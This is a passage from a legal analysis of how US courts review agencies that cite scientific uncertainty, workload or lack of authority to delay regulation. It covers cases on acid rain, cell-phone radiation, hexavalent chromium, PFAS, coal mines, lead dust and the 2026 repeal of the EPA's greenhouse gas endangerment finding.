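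Everyone in the case accepted that acid rain does harm, but the EPA did not have enough evidence to choose a level for the standard, which the statute required to be neither too high nor too low. An endangerment finding requires no such number, as the D.C. Circuit had told Texas two years earlier, so the same gaps in the evidence would not have kept the EPA from finding that acid rain was dangerous. Whether uncertainty is profound therefore depends on the question the agency has to answer.

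The EPA issued the new standards in late 2024, more than twelve years after postponing them. It cut the secondary limit for sulfur oxides from 500 parts per billion to 10, as Guillén (2026) reports in *Trump admin wins defense of Biden-era EPA air rule*. But the health-based limit was already more protective in practice, so the EPA did not expect the new limit to require any improvement in air quality. The agency left the secondary limits for nitrogen oxides and particulate matter unchanged.

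The Center for Biological Diversity sued again, arguing that the EPA should have consulted the Fish and Wildlife Service about endangered species. On August 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the standards. Chief Judge Srinivasan answered that the EPA had no duty to consult because the new rule had no environmental effects, since polluted areas already had to meet limits at least as strict. Uncertainty played no part in the ruling as Guillén describes it.

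In 2014 the judges accepted data collection as a valid step toward dealing with acid rain, but they set no date for the next step. The EPA may still have been right in 2012 that it couldn't pick a number, but the ruling let it take as long as it liked to find one.

### Cell phones and the unanswered studies

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how much radio-frequency energy a phone or cell tower may expose people to. The limits date from 1996 and protect against heating of body tissue. Whether weaker exposure causes other harm is disputed. In 2013 the FCC asked the public whether the limits were still adequate, and in 2019 it closed the inquiry without changing them.

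In the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), the FCC maintained that the evidence showed no problem below the existing limits and did not plead uncertainty. The case is therefore about contrary evidence, which an agency has to address whether it claims to know the answer or says the science is too uncertain for anyone to know.

Critics had sent in studies suggesting damage to sperm, memory and the nervous system, along with about 200 comments from people who reported radiation sickness in themselves or their families. The FCC responded mainly by quoting the FDA, which had said that the weight or "totality" of the evidence did not show harm. Judge Wilkins found that these statements gave a conclusion without reasons, much like the two-sentence affidavit in the case about sore horses. The FCC was free to rely on the FDA's expertise, but somebody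 had to explain why the studies were unpersuasive. The FCC also noted that no other health agency had urged it to tighten the limits, but Wilkins replied that the agencies' silence didn't show whether they had looked at the evidence.

One agency, the Interior Department, had in fact written to express concern about migratory birds near communication towers. It had also called the FCC's heat-based criterion nearly 30 years out of date, but the FCC never mentioned its letter.

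The court upheld the same order's treatment of cancer. Two studies had found more of certain tumors in rodents exposed to the radiation. The FCC explained that it did not apply the larger study's results to people because the animals received radiation over their whole bodies, at higher levels and for longer than people do, and from older phone technology. It also cited a detailed critique of both studies by an international scientific commission. Wilkins thought the FCC should have mentioned that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified this radiation as possibly carcinogenic, but he found the explanation adequate overall.

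Judge Henderson would have upheld the whole order. She objected that the majority relied on five tentative research articles from a record of more than 10,500 pages. One of them, a literature review, listed 31 studies that found no significant effect on human behavior and 20 that found one. In at least four of those 20, the effect was an improvement. She may well be right about the science. Wilkins replied that the FCC would probably have won if it had written what she wrote.

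So an agency can meet this requirement fairly easily, with a few pages of reasons that specialists might still dispute. The judges did not decide whether the limits were safe. They told the FCC to explain its reasoning, particularly on children, long-term exposure and wildlife, but gave it no deadline. Dreid (2026) reported in *Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks* that the Environmental Health Trust was still asking the FCC to comply on April 1, 2026, more than four years after the ruling.

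### Two workplace hazards

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lost one case about scientific uncertainty and won another, fifteen months apart, in the Third Circuit Court of Appeals.

OSHA lost a case over hexavalent chromium, which industry uses for chrome plating and in welding stainless steel. In 1971 the agency had adopted a limit of 100 micrograms per cubic meter of air, based on a 1943 recommendation that relied on reports from the 1920s. None of those reports considered cancer. In 1993 the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned for a much lower limit. OSHA agreed that there was clear evidence of extra lung cancer at the existing limit. It expected to propose a rule by March 1995, but missed that date and nine later ones.

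OSHA commissioned an analysis, which estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at the limit would cause between 88 and 342 extra cancer deaths per thousand workers. The analysis did not control for smoking or asbestos exposure, and partly for that reason the Third Circuit declined in 1998 to order OSHA to act. Industry groups urged the agency to wait for a better study from Johns Hopkins University.

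The study came out in August 2000. It found that the workers were 2.24 times as likely to die of lung cancer as people without exposure, and it had smoking information for most of them. OSHA responded by postponing the rule again, and in December 2001 it reclassified the project as a "long-term action" with no date.

By the time Public Citizen returned to court, OSHA had a new list of uncertainties. The Hopkins researchers had acknowledged limits in their exposure estimates. It was unclear whether all chromium compounds, particularly those in pigments, were equally dangerous. OSHA also had to work out what limit many different industries could feasibly meet. At oral argument, its lawyer admitted that a rule might take another ten or twenty years, or might never be issued.

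In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Chao* (2002), Chief Judge Becker of the Third Circuit conceded that the evidence might be imperfect and the feasibility question very difficult. But the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires OSHA to set standards on the "best available evidence", which he read as virtually forbidding delay in pursuit of certainty. He refused to let the question about pigments hold up protection for thousands of workers who handled other compounds. OSHA had known about that question for more than four years and did not claim to have done anything to resolve it.

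The court directed OSHA to proceed and gave the two sides sixty days to agree on a timetable through mediation. OSHA had announced a rulemaking three weeks earlier, after pointed questions from the judges. In 2004 it proposed cutting the limit from 52 micrograms to 1, according to the Third Circuit's *Pub Citizen Health v. OSHA*. The 52 is the old limit of 100, measured as pure chromium. Public Citizen reported a January 18, 2006 deadline for the final rule. OSHA's *Settlement Agreement* with manufacturers and unions dates the final standards February 28, 2006, more than twelve years after the petition.

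OSHA won a lawsuit over its refusal to regulate metalworking fluids, the coolants and lubricants that machinists use to cut and grind metal. About 1.2 million workers came into contact with them. In 1993, the United Auto Workers petitioned OSHA to regulate the fluids, and the agency took ten years to refuse. After the union sued, OSHA sent the court its formal denial along with its brief.

A 15-member advisory committee unanimously accepted that these fluids cause skin and lung disease, including asthma, and a majority wanted a binding rule. Only a minority thought there was adequate evidence that current formulations cause cancer. OSHA argued that the science did not establish a link to cancer or provide an effective way to choose a limit. The fluids come in many types and mixtures, which probably differ in their effects, and none of the committee's studies quantified the risk.

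In *International Union, UAW v. Chao* (2004), Judge Barry of the Third Circuit upheld OSHA's refusal to regulate metalworking fluids. She distinguished an earlier case on hexavalent chromium, in which many lives had been at stake and OSHA had promised a rule. OSHA had never concluded that the fluids needed one. She also accepted that OSHA could put its limited resources into three deadlier substances first, including hexavalent chromium.

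Agencies should be careful about citing this decision as support for a scientific excuse. Barry did not find the evidence too poor for a reasoned judgment, and nobody disputed that the fluids could cause debilitating illness. The gaps in the science mattered mainly because OSHA would have had to do a great deal of work to fill them. She also read the statute as leaving OSHA free to decide whether to start that work. An agency with that freedom doesn't need profound uncertainty to justify not regulating.

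### PFAS in food

A current dispute concerns PFAS, a large family of industrial chemicals that persist in the environment and contaminate food. In November 2023 the Tucson Environmental Justice Task Force and two allies petitioned the FDA for limits in foods such as lettuce, milk, eggs and salmon. They named 30 PFAS and generally asked for limits of 0.05 parts per billion, about the lowest level the test method can detect (Keller and Heckman, *FDA Releases Response Letter Denying Request to Set Temporary PFAS Tolerances*, 2026).

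The FDA first replied that it could give no timeline because of competing priorities and limited resources, the Arizona Daily Star reported. It did not mention the science. In January 2025 the group sued over the delay. In April 2026 a federal judge in Arizona gave the FDA until June 30 to decide, according to *FDA Has Until June to Decide on PFAS Limits in Food* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). *Federal Court Sets June 30 Deadline for FDA Response* (Beveridge & Diamond, 2026) points out that the order required an answer but did not require limits.

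The FDA denied the petition on June 17. The law firm Dechert (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that the "data and methodologies relating to PFAS are in flux". On its own, that is no better a reason than "substantial uncertainty". Data are in flux in any field with ongoing research, and the newness of the Johns Hopkins study was not enough to excuse OSHA.

The FDA's letter went beyond the phrase and identified specific gaps. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Material Concerns*, the agency objected that the petition lacked three things the FDA typically relies on: toxicological reference values (estimates of how much of a substance a person can take in without harm) for some of the PFAS, exposure data, and an analysis of whether food producers could achieve the limits. ArentFox Schiff's *Food Fight* adds that the FDA cited evolving methods of analysis. The petitioners had also made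 the petition easier to deny by asking for limits based on what laboratories can detect instead of on what harms people.

The denial can still be challenged on three grounds. Toxicological values were missing for only some of the chemicals, so their absence doesn't explain why the FDA set no limits on the rest. The FDA also faulted the petition for omitting information, but the test under *Massachusetts* is whether enough information exists, whatever its source. Finally, there is contrary evidence for the FDA to answer. Perkins (2026) reports that the EPA has found food to be the biggest source of PFAS exposure, and that tests of some contaminated foods found as much PFAS in one serving as in many glasses of contaminated water.

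The day after the denial, the FDA announced that it would set allowable levels for certain PFAS in bottled water. This weakens any claim that no judgment about PFAS is possible, although the FDA can reply that the EPA has already done much of the work on drinking water, while no one has done the same work on clams.

The FDA's safest defense is probably the legal claim, also made in its letter, that the food law lets the agency decide whether and when to set limits. If that is right, *Massachusetts* helps the petitioners much less, because that decision concerned a statute that calls for a particular judgment. The Tucson group's complaint about delay is now moot, but on July 1 the judge allowed the group to challenge the denial itself. Dechert lists August 3 as the deadline for the new complaint, with the FDA's response due in September.

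### What an agency has to show

None of these opinions sets out a complete test, but together they require four things of an agency that claims it cannot make a judgment its statute calls for.

1. **Name the missing fact.** The EPA could point to dry deposits that nobody could measure properly. An agency that says only that more research would be useful has described residual uncertainty.
2. **Explain why its absence prevents the judgment.** The missing fact has to bear on the question in the statute. This is easier when the statute demands a precise standard than when it asks whether harm is reasonably foreseeable. A gap that affects one part of a problem does not excuse inaction on the rest.
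3. **Answer the contrary evidence.** The agency needn't refute every study, but it has to give its own reasons for discounting the ones that challenge its basic premise. Its lawyers can't supply those reasons later, and neither can a sympathetic judge.
4. **Say what would resolve the doubt.** Ideally the agency is already working on it.

The fourth requirement has the weakest legal support. Randolph relied on the EPA's field program, but he expressly did not decide whether the agency could have done nothing after finding its standards inadequate. A judge less worried about delay could treat the program as a point in the EPA's favor rather than as a requirement.

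### Whether an agency can manufacture its own uncertainty

An agency that does not want to regulate might satisfy the first two requirements by neglecting its work. If it never funds studies or installs monitors, it can truthfully report that the data do not exist.

Judges have some protection against this. Becker counted OSHA's neglect of the pigment question against the agency, and White expected an agency to justify repealing a rule before looking for more evidence. Other people can also do the research, as Johns Hopkins did on chromium. But no petitioner is likely to build a national network of air monitors, and judges have little power to make an agency build one. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, a judge can reject the excuse but can't order the research unless a statute requires that particular study.

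The objection is strongest against an agency that never investigated the danger. OSHA lost the chromium case partly because it had commissioned and endorsed an estimate of the deaths, and it won the metalworking fluids case partly because nobody had produced such an estimate. An agency that suspects a danger may therefore be on safer legal ground if it doesn't measure it. The requirement to use the "best available evidence" doesn't remove the incentive not to measure if, as Barry read the statute, it applies only once OSHA has decided to write a rule.

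## Reasons for waiting other than the science

An agency with enough evidence to judge a danger may still want to delay judging it. The most common reason is that it has too much other work. The EPA gave less common reasons in 2003, when it said that the President preferred voluntary programs and that regulating cars might complicate diplomacy. The Supreme Court rejected those reasons. Since the ruling, judges and scholars have disagreed about whether the Court ruled out every reason unrelated to the science or only reasons like the EPA's.

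### The case for "not now"

In *The Law of "Not Now"*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2014) give a full defense of agencies that wait. Sunstein had recently run the White House office that reviews major regulations, where officials often decide that a rule should wait. He and Vermeule begin by arguing that agencies cannot do everything at once, so they have to set priorities by judging which policies matter most. They conclude that an agency may defer a decision simply because it thinks the time is wrong, unless a fair reading of the statute suggests otherwise.

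The article's argument extends well beyond tight budgets. According to The Regulatory Review's *How Should We Judge Agencies' Decisions "Not to Decide?"*, which summarizes an early version of the article, an agency choosing what to work on could consider factors that it could not lawfully consider when writing the rule. These include the President's preferences, other agencies' interests, effects on employment and bills pending in Congress. For example, if a statute tells an agency to limit a chemical on health grounds alone, the agency could not weaken the limit to save jobs, but on this view it could consider jobs when deciding whether to start work on the limit this year or in three years.

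Sunstein and Vermeule put three limits on this freedom. First, an agency must obey a statutory deadline, although they would excuse an agency that cannot meet the deadline while following the procedures the APA requires. Second, an agency may not circumvent its statute. If Congress has said or implied that the agency "shall" make a determination, the agency cannot refuse because it disagrees with Congress's policy. It must decide whether to issue a rule, but it doesn't have to issue one. Third, an agency may not abdicate by repeatedly postponing a decision until the statute has no effect, even if the statute only says "may".

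The ban on abdication would be hard for a judge to apply. OSHA missed ten target dates for its chromium proposal and had a reason each time. A judge reviewing one postponement will usually find it reasonable, and the principle includes no test for how many reasonable postponements add up to nullifying the statute. Sunstein and Vermeule acknowledge a related difficulty with moratoria on new rules, especially when the motive is political.

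### The conflict with Massachusetts v. EPA

The considerations that Sunstein and Vermeule would allow look a lot like the policy reasons the EPA gave in 2003. They admit that this is a problem because the 2007 decision, as The Regulatory Review quotes them, "seems to hold" that an agency deciding whether to decide may consider only what would be relevant to the decision itself. Under section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, the only relevant question is whether a pollutant contributes to a danger.

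Read that strictly, the decision would not let the EPA justify waiting even by a lack of money or staff, since neither affects whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. Yet under *Heckler v. Chaney*, an agency can decline to enforce a law because it is short of money, and a court will normally not review the choice. It is hard to see why the same shortage should be irrelevant when the agency is deciding which dangers to study first.

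Two passages in Stevens's opinion could support a looser reading. He allowed the EPA to explain why it "cannot or will not" make the judgment, and he wrote that it had "significant latitude" over the timing of its regulations. But he was describing the regulations that follow an endangerment finding, and he did not say that the latitude extended to the timing of the finding itself.

Freeman and Vermeule (2007), in *Massachusetts v. EPA: From Politics to Expertise*, had already explained the case differently. (Adrian Vermeule is an author of both articles.) They link the decision to the justices' growing worry that political officials, particularly in the Bush administration, were overriding agencies' experts. They call the Court's solution "expertise-forcing", meaning that the Court was trying to make the agency use its own expert judgment, free of outside political pressure, including from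 the White House.

Freeman and Vermeule's view fits the facts of 2003 quite well, since the EPA's general counsel had withdrawn his predecessor's view of the agency's powers only days before the denial. If they are right, the requirement that reasons conform to the statute exists mainly to keep the White House from answering a scientific question that Congress gave to the EPA.

The two accounts differ most over the President's role. If the White House asks the EPA to hold off on regulating a pollutant until after a trade negotiation, *The Law of "Not Now"* treats the request as a legitimate consideration for the agency. On the expertise-forcing account, the Court was trying to keep such requests out of the agency's decision. An agency that is short of staff would have little trouble justifying a delay under either account, because a staff shortage is not an instruction about the science.

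The expertise-forcing account explains the decision better, but it is harder to turn into a workable rule. Congress gave the judgment to the EPA's Administrator, whom the President appoints and can dismiss, so some political influence is built into the statute. A judge also sees only the reasons an agency puts in its letter, so officials who have learned from the EPA's 2003 refusal will cite workload and not mention the President.

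### Coal mines and the EPA's workload

A case about coal mines tested whether workload is a good enough reason to wait. On June 16, 2010, Earthjustice petitioned the EPA on behalf of WildEarth Guardians and other environmental groups to regulate air pollution from the mines. Under Section 111 of the Clean Air Act, the Administrator "shall" publish a list of categories of stationary sources, such as factories and power plants, and revise it "from time to time". He "shall include" a category if "in his judgment" it contributes significantly to dangerous air pollution. This test is similar to the one for cars. Once he lists a category, he has a year to propose standards for it.

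The petitioners had evidence that coal mines met this test. The mines produced 10.5 percent of American emissions of methane, a greenhouse gas. People near some mines had seen orange clouds of nitrogen dioxide from blasting. The petitioners later sent data linking mines in the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, to other pollutants at levels above the national limits.

The EPA denied the petition on April 30, 2013. It said that it had not decided whether coal mines contributed to a danger and that it might take up the question in future. Its reasons were all about resources:

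- The budget of the office responsible had fallen 12 percent in real terms since 2006, its staff had shrunk, and automatic federal spending cuts had just reduced the agency's funds again.
- The same office had 45 national rules to review or issue by September 2014, and was defending 15 others against challenges.
- Transportation and electricity together produced more than 60 percent of the country's greenhouse gas emissions in 2011, and coal mines about 1 percent, so the agency was dealing with the largest sources first.

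WildEarth Guardians argued that this repeated the mistake of 2003, because the EPA was again using policy reasons to avoid a scientific judgment. In the D.C. Circuit's *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), Judge Edwards rejected the comparison for a unanimous panel. He wrote that in 2003 the EPA had wrongly denied having any authority, whereas here it had put off a decision that it agreed it could make. Its reasons also served the statute, because moving staff from power plants to coal mines might increase total emissions, the opposite of what Congress wanted. He read the words "from time to time" and "in his judgment" as leaving the Administrator some choice about when to add a source.

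Edwards also relied on an earlier case in which the D.C. Circuit upheld the National Marine Fisheries Service's refusal to impose emergency speed limits on ships to protect right whales. The Service had refused because working on them would delay a broader plan to protect the whales. But it was already writing permanent speed limits, while the EPA had made no promises about coal mines.

The outcome is sensible, but the distinction between timing and substance is weaker than Edwards made it sound. The 2003 denial was also partly about timing, since the EPA had said that standards would not be appropriate at that time. The two cases differ mainly because the EPA did not dispute Congress's policy in 2013. It documented its budget and backlog, and it ranked pollution sources by a measure that the Clean Air Act makes relevant. Sunstein and Vermeule would approve of that, and Freeman and Vermeule's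 account gives no reason to object, because nothing in the opinion suggests that the White House wanted coal mines left unregulated.

*WildEarth Guardians* did not follow the strict reading of *Massachusetts*. Edwards accepted the EPA's backlog as a "reasonable explanation" under the 2007 test, even though the backlog has no bearing on whether methane from mines is dangerous. An agency in the D.C. Circuit that wants to wait is now better off citing its workload than scientific uncertainty.

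That gives agencies a lot of discretion to delay. The EPA took almost three years to reply that it was too busy, and it did not say when it would have time. Any agency can produce a list of overdue rules. An administration that dislikes a program can also ask Congress for less money to run it, or leave posts empty, and then truthfully report a shortage. Edwards did not have to consider a shortage of that kind. The ban on abdication would presumably apply to it, but a judge would need to see several refusals, probably over several years, before finding that an agency had abdicated.

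### The repeal of the endangerment finding

On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, along with every federal greenhouse gas standard for motor vehicles. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on February 18 (91 Fed. Reg. 7686). The EPA now says that it has no judgment to make, and would have no duty to regulate even if it made one. It does not ask for more time in the rule.

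The EPA at first attacked the science. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* describes the agency's claims in its August 2025 proposal. The EPA asserted that many assumptions behind the 2009 finding were "unduly pessimistic", that its predecessors had ignored the benefits of climate change, and that the pace of warming and its consequences were significantly uncertain. It based these claims on a report that five scientists had written for the Department of Energy. The Harvard program says the five hold "fringe views", while Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, calls them five of the top people in the field.

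Climate scientists objected strongly in their comments on the proposal. The critics included the National Academy of Sciences, whose 2001 report the EPA had used to justify its first refusal. The commenters said that the finding had been sound in 2009 and that the evidence for it had grown since. A federal court also ruled that the administration had broken the law when it set up the group of five.

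The EPA then dropped the scientific argument. It wrote in the final rule that the Administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 analysis, but it neither evaluated the science nor relied on it. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program thinks the agency probably concluded that its scientific claims would not stand up in court. That inference is reasonable because "significant uncertainties" would not have met the test in *Massachusetts*, and the weight of the comments was against any stronger claim. Under *State Farm*, the EPA would also have had to explain what was wrong with its earlier reasoning.

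### The argument that the EPA has no authority

The EPA's main argument in the final rule is legal. The EPA reads "air pollution" in section 202(a)(1), which the Act does not define, to mean pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as smog does when people breathe it. Carbon dioxide from a car instead mixes into the global atmosphere and does harm by changing the climate. The EPA argues that Congress did not have that kind of harm in mind.

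*Massachusetts v. EPA* is an obvious obstacle. The agency answers that the Court decided only that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the Act's general definition. It argues that "air pollution" in section 202(a)(1) is a separate phrase with a narrower meaning. It also cites two more recent Supreme Court decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency may settle a question of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute and told judges to find the best reading themselves.

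This is a weak reading of the 2007 decision. Stevens went beyond the definition and held that the EPA had authority to regulate greenhouse gases from new motor vehicles. He also said the EPA had to judge whether these gases contribute to climate change, which makes little sense if the section doesn't cover climate change. The Act's definition of "welfare" expressly includes effects on climate. The end of deference doesn't clearly help the EPA either. In 2007 Scalia would have upheld the agency's reading because it was at least reasonable, but the agency now has to persuade a court that its reading is the best one.

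The argument has a better chance in the Supreme Court than in the D.C. Circuit, which has to follow *Massachusetts* unless the Supreme Court narrows or overrules it. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court.

A court ruling that the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no power to regulate greenhouse gases would also last longer than an EPA finding that the gases are harmless. The next administration could review the evidence and reverse that finding, but after such a ruling only Congress could give the EPA the power. The Harvard program believes the EPA chose the legal argument to stop future administrations from using the Act against climate change at all.

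*Massachusetts* does very little to prevent an agency from refusing to regulate on the ground that it lacks the power to act. The case's rule about uncertainty applies to an agency that has a judgment to make and would prefer not to make it, and an agency that denies having the power to act never reaches that judgment.

### The argument that regulating would be futile

The EPA's other ground is that greenhouse gas standards for vehicles are futile, which would matter if a court found that the agency did have authority to set them. When it announced the repeal, the EPA said that even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from all U.S. vehicles would have an immaterial effect on global climate indicators through 2100. In the EPA's view, the Act does not require standards that would do nothing about the danger they are supposed to address.

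Critics reply that this is a scientific claim presented as a legal one. To say how much difference the standards would make by 2100, the EPA has to estimate future emissions and how strongly the climate will respond to them, which are both questions for climate scientists. It then has to decide how small a change is immaterial, which it can't determine from a model.

The challengers' more specific complaint is about how the EPA reached its answer. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes a motion in which they say that the EPA based the futility argument in its proposal on the same five scientists' draft report, then replaced that report in the final rule with a new analysis, using methods, data and assumptions that the public had never seen. Four petitions ask the EPA to reconsider the rule and let people comment on the new modeling. Challengers take this route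 because the Clean Air Act generally lets them raise in court only the objections they made during the comment period. If the grounds for an objection arose later, they have to take it to the agency first.

In response to the broader charge, the EPA says it isn't disputing the science. It says it used the same types of models as earlier administrations, so a person can accept mainstream climate science and still conclude that American vehicle standards would barely affect warming.

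That is a fair reply to the charge that the futility argument is climate denial in disguise. But the argument is not purely legal, because it relies on a forecast for the year 2100, which is a factual claim. A court can ask whether the EPA explained the forecast and let the public test it. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the agency's August 2025 proposal, which treated rates of warming as significantly uncertain. Six months later, the agency was confident enough about those rates to call a whole class of regulation futile.

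The futility argument also fits poorly with the statute. The test in section 202(a)(1) is whether emissions from new vehicles "cause, or contribute to" dangerous pollution, not whether controlling them would solve the problem. The EPA had made a similar argument in 2007, saying that growth in China and India would cancel out any American reductions. Stevens answered that governments usually deal with large problems step by step, and that lower American emissions would slow the global increase whatever other countries did. He was deciding only whether Massachusetts had standing, so his answer doesn't settle what the EPA may consider under section 202. But in 2012 the D.C. Circuit also rejected an argument that the EPA had failed to show that its first greenhouse gas standards for cars would meaningfully reduce the danger.

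If judges accepted futility as a reason not to regulate, an agency could call each source of a global problem negligible and never regulate any of them, because almost any single source is small compared with the whole.

### The lawsuits

Seventeen health and environmental organizations challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit on the day it was published. Their case, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, No. 26-1037, is now the lead case in a large group. Massachusetts sued on March 19, with 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia and 12 local governments. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) also lists suits by a labor union, an electric transportation trade association, Native American tribes and a group of young people. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states have joined on the EPA's side.

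Most of the dispute so far has been about the schedule. In April, many of the challengers asked the court to postpone the main briefs until the EPA had dealt with the requests to reconsider. In June, environmental and health groups filed another suit, challenging the procedure the agency had followed (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). On July 29, a large group of challengers asked for a 30-day pause so that the EPA could act on the requests. The agency and its allied states opposed the pause.

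Menton sees the motion as a stalling tactic with a trivial excuse. He has a point that it is odd to sue at once and then ask for delay. But the excuse is not trivial, because if the judges reject the EPA's legal argument, the repeal may depend entirely on the futility analysis, which nobody outside the agency had a chance to comment on.

The young challengers, by contrast, wanted the court to move faster. They asked it to suspend the repeal while the case went on, arguing that higher emissions would threaten their lives and violate their rights under the Fifth Amendment and the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. The other challengers took no position on the request.

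On October 5, 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the rule, finding that the young people had not met the "stringent" requirements for doing so, and also refused to pause the case. It left the judges who will hear the main arguments to settle a dispute about which documents belong in the record. These rulings don't show what the court thinks of the EPA's two grounds. The arguments for suspending the rule were about constitutional and religious rights, whereas the organizations in the lead case rely on the Clean Air Act and the APA, according to *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (Martire, 2026).

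The court gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their briefs, so it is very unlikely to decide the case before 2027. Until it does, the repeal stays in force and there are no federal greenhouse gas standards for new cars.

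## Statutory deadlines

Some statutes contain an action-forcing deadline, a date by which an agency must decide something or issue a rule. The statute in *Massachusetts v. EPA* did not, so the states that won the case could not make the EPA decide by a set date. When there is a deadline, the main question is whether it has passed. Without one, a plaintiff must persuade a judge that the agency has waited unreasonably long, and the agency can reply that it is busy or that the science is hard.

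Plaintiffs in both situations can sue under section 706(1) of the APA. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, the U.S. Supreme Court limited such suits to discrete actions that the law requires, and added that a delay cannot be unreasonable if the agency never had to act. The environmental groups in that case also tried to hold the Bureau of Land Management to its own plan to monitor an area for damage from off-road vehicles and close it "if warranted". Justice Scalia treated the plan as a statement of priorities, unlike a statutory command to issue regulations by a certain date. He worried that judges who enforced broad goals would end up running agencies day to day. One of his examples of such a goal came from a law requiring the government to manage a park in New Orleans to preserve knowledge of the history of jazz.

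A deadline for a particular rule usually avoids this problem, because Congress has named the act and made it compulsory.

### Delay when there is no date

For delays without a deadline, most courts use six factors that the D.C. Circuit set out in 1984 in *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, usually called *TRAC*. In substance they are:

1. A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.
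2. If Congress has given a timetable, or some other sign of the speed it expects, that may show what is reasonable.
3. Delay is harder to excuse when it threatens human health or welfare than when the interests at stake are economic.
4. The court should consider whether hurrying this action would hold up work of equal or greater importance.
5. It should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
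6. A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency has done nothing improper.

The plaintiffs in *TRAC* wanted the FCC to decide whether AT&T owed its customers refunds for alleged overcharges. They had waited about five years and still lost, mainly because the FCC assured the court that it was now moving quickly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the D.C. Circuit has never explained how the *TRAC* factors relate to each other, and quotes a critic who thinks judges can use them to reach almost any conclusion. The length of the delay usually matters most. One survey of the decisions put the threshold for unreasonable delay at "several years", with courts often ruling a delay too long after two or three.

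The factors favored the plaintiffs in *In re A Community Voice* (2017), a case in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and much of the West. In 2001 the EPA had limited lead in household dust to 40 micrograms per square foot on floors and 250 on window sills. It aimed to keep children's blood lead below a level that scientists then thought safe. By 2012 the Centers for Disease Control had concluded that no safe level was known, and that a blood lead level half the EPA's target should prompt a public health response.

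In 2009 several groups petitioned the EPA to cut the dust limits to 10 and 100 and to tighten the definition of lead-based paint. The EPA granted the petition within months, then spent years on methods and surveys. A survey finished in October 2015 indicated that lower levels were feasible, but the agency did nothing further. When the groups sued in August 2016, the EPA estimated that it might propose a rule in 2021 and finish it in 2023.

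There was no deadline for updating the limits, so Judge Schroeder first had to find a duty to act. She found one in the lead-paint statutes and another in the APA's instruction to conclude matters within a reasonable time. The factors were then fairly easy to apply. The EPA had taken eight years and wanted six more, Congress had asked for speed, and the EPA itself called lead poisoning the leading environmental health threat to young children. Schroeder was willing to assume that the agency had other priorities and had acted in good faith, but still ordered a proposed rule within 90 days and a final one a year later.

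Judge N. R. Smith dissented because he thought the EPA had no duty for the court to enforce. The statute provided only that the rules "may be amended", and in granting the petition the EPA had promised only to "begin an appropriate proceeding", which it did. His reading of "may" is the more natural one. But Schroeder responded well to his argument about the petition, pointing out that it would let an agency avoid judicial review by granting every petition and then doing nothing.

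Sunstein, who co-wrote the defense of agencies that say "not now", welcomed the ruling in a January 2018 column for BloombergQuint. He still thought courts are usually right not to intervene, and he pointed out that Congress seldom sets deadlines, so most agencies are free to wait.

The EPA could not plead scientific uncertainty in the lead case because it did not dispute the science. Disputed science helped the agency in a more recent Ninth Circuit case, *In re Pesticide Action Network North America* (2026). Farmworker and environmental groups had petitioned the EPA in November 2021 to act against organophosphate pesticides, and in June 2025 they asked for a court order. Three judges refused, writing that four years was shorter than the delays their court had generally found unreasonable. The two sides also disagreed sharply about how much more work the EPA's preliminary risk assessments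 needed, and the petitioners conceded that three of the thirteen pesticides were a lower priority. On that record, the judges could not find that the risk to people justified an order covering all thirteen. Doubt about the science is not one of the six *TRAC* factors, but it can still weaken a plaintiff's claim that delay is endangering health.

A deadline also worked against the petitioners. In 2022 Congress had given the EPA until October 1, 2026, to finish its regular review of pesticides, and the judges took this as a sign that the agency needed the time. They left the groups free to return after that date, and warned that the balance would change if the EPA still had no timetable for the most dangerous chemicals. The EPA had already admitted that it would not finish reviewing any of the thirteen on time. (The decision is unpublished, so it generally doesn't bind later panels.)

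### When the date has passed

Courts disagree about whether they must order an agency to act once it has missed a statutory deadline. The leading case for the view that they must is *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt*, which the Congressional Research Service describes in detail. The Secretary of the Interior had missed a one-year deadline for designating the critical habitat of the Rio Grande silvery minnow, an endangered fish. He blamed a backlog that had built up while Congress froze spending on such work for 13 months. The Tenth Circuit rejected this excuse because section 706(1) provides that courts "shall" compel action unlawfully withheld, which it read as mandatory. The Ninth Circuit also takes this approach, under which judges do not weigh the *TRAC* factors once an agency has missed the deadline.

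When an agency misses a statutory deadline, the D.C. Circuit counts that heavily against the agency but still weighs other factors before ordering it to act. In *In re Barr Laboratories*, the FDA admitted that it had repeatedly missed a 180-day deadline for deciding on applications to sell generic drugs. The court refused to order a decision on Barr's application because the FDA was late on other companies' applications too, and an order would have moved Barr to the front of the queue and everyone else back a place.

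That is a sensible reason for not helping one company jump a queue, but it is weaker when the plaintiff wants a rule that would protect the public, since there is no queue of identical applicants for a general rule. Even so, a plaintiff in the D.C. Circuit has to be ready to argue about the agency's workload as well as the missed deadline.

### A date that did not require a rule

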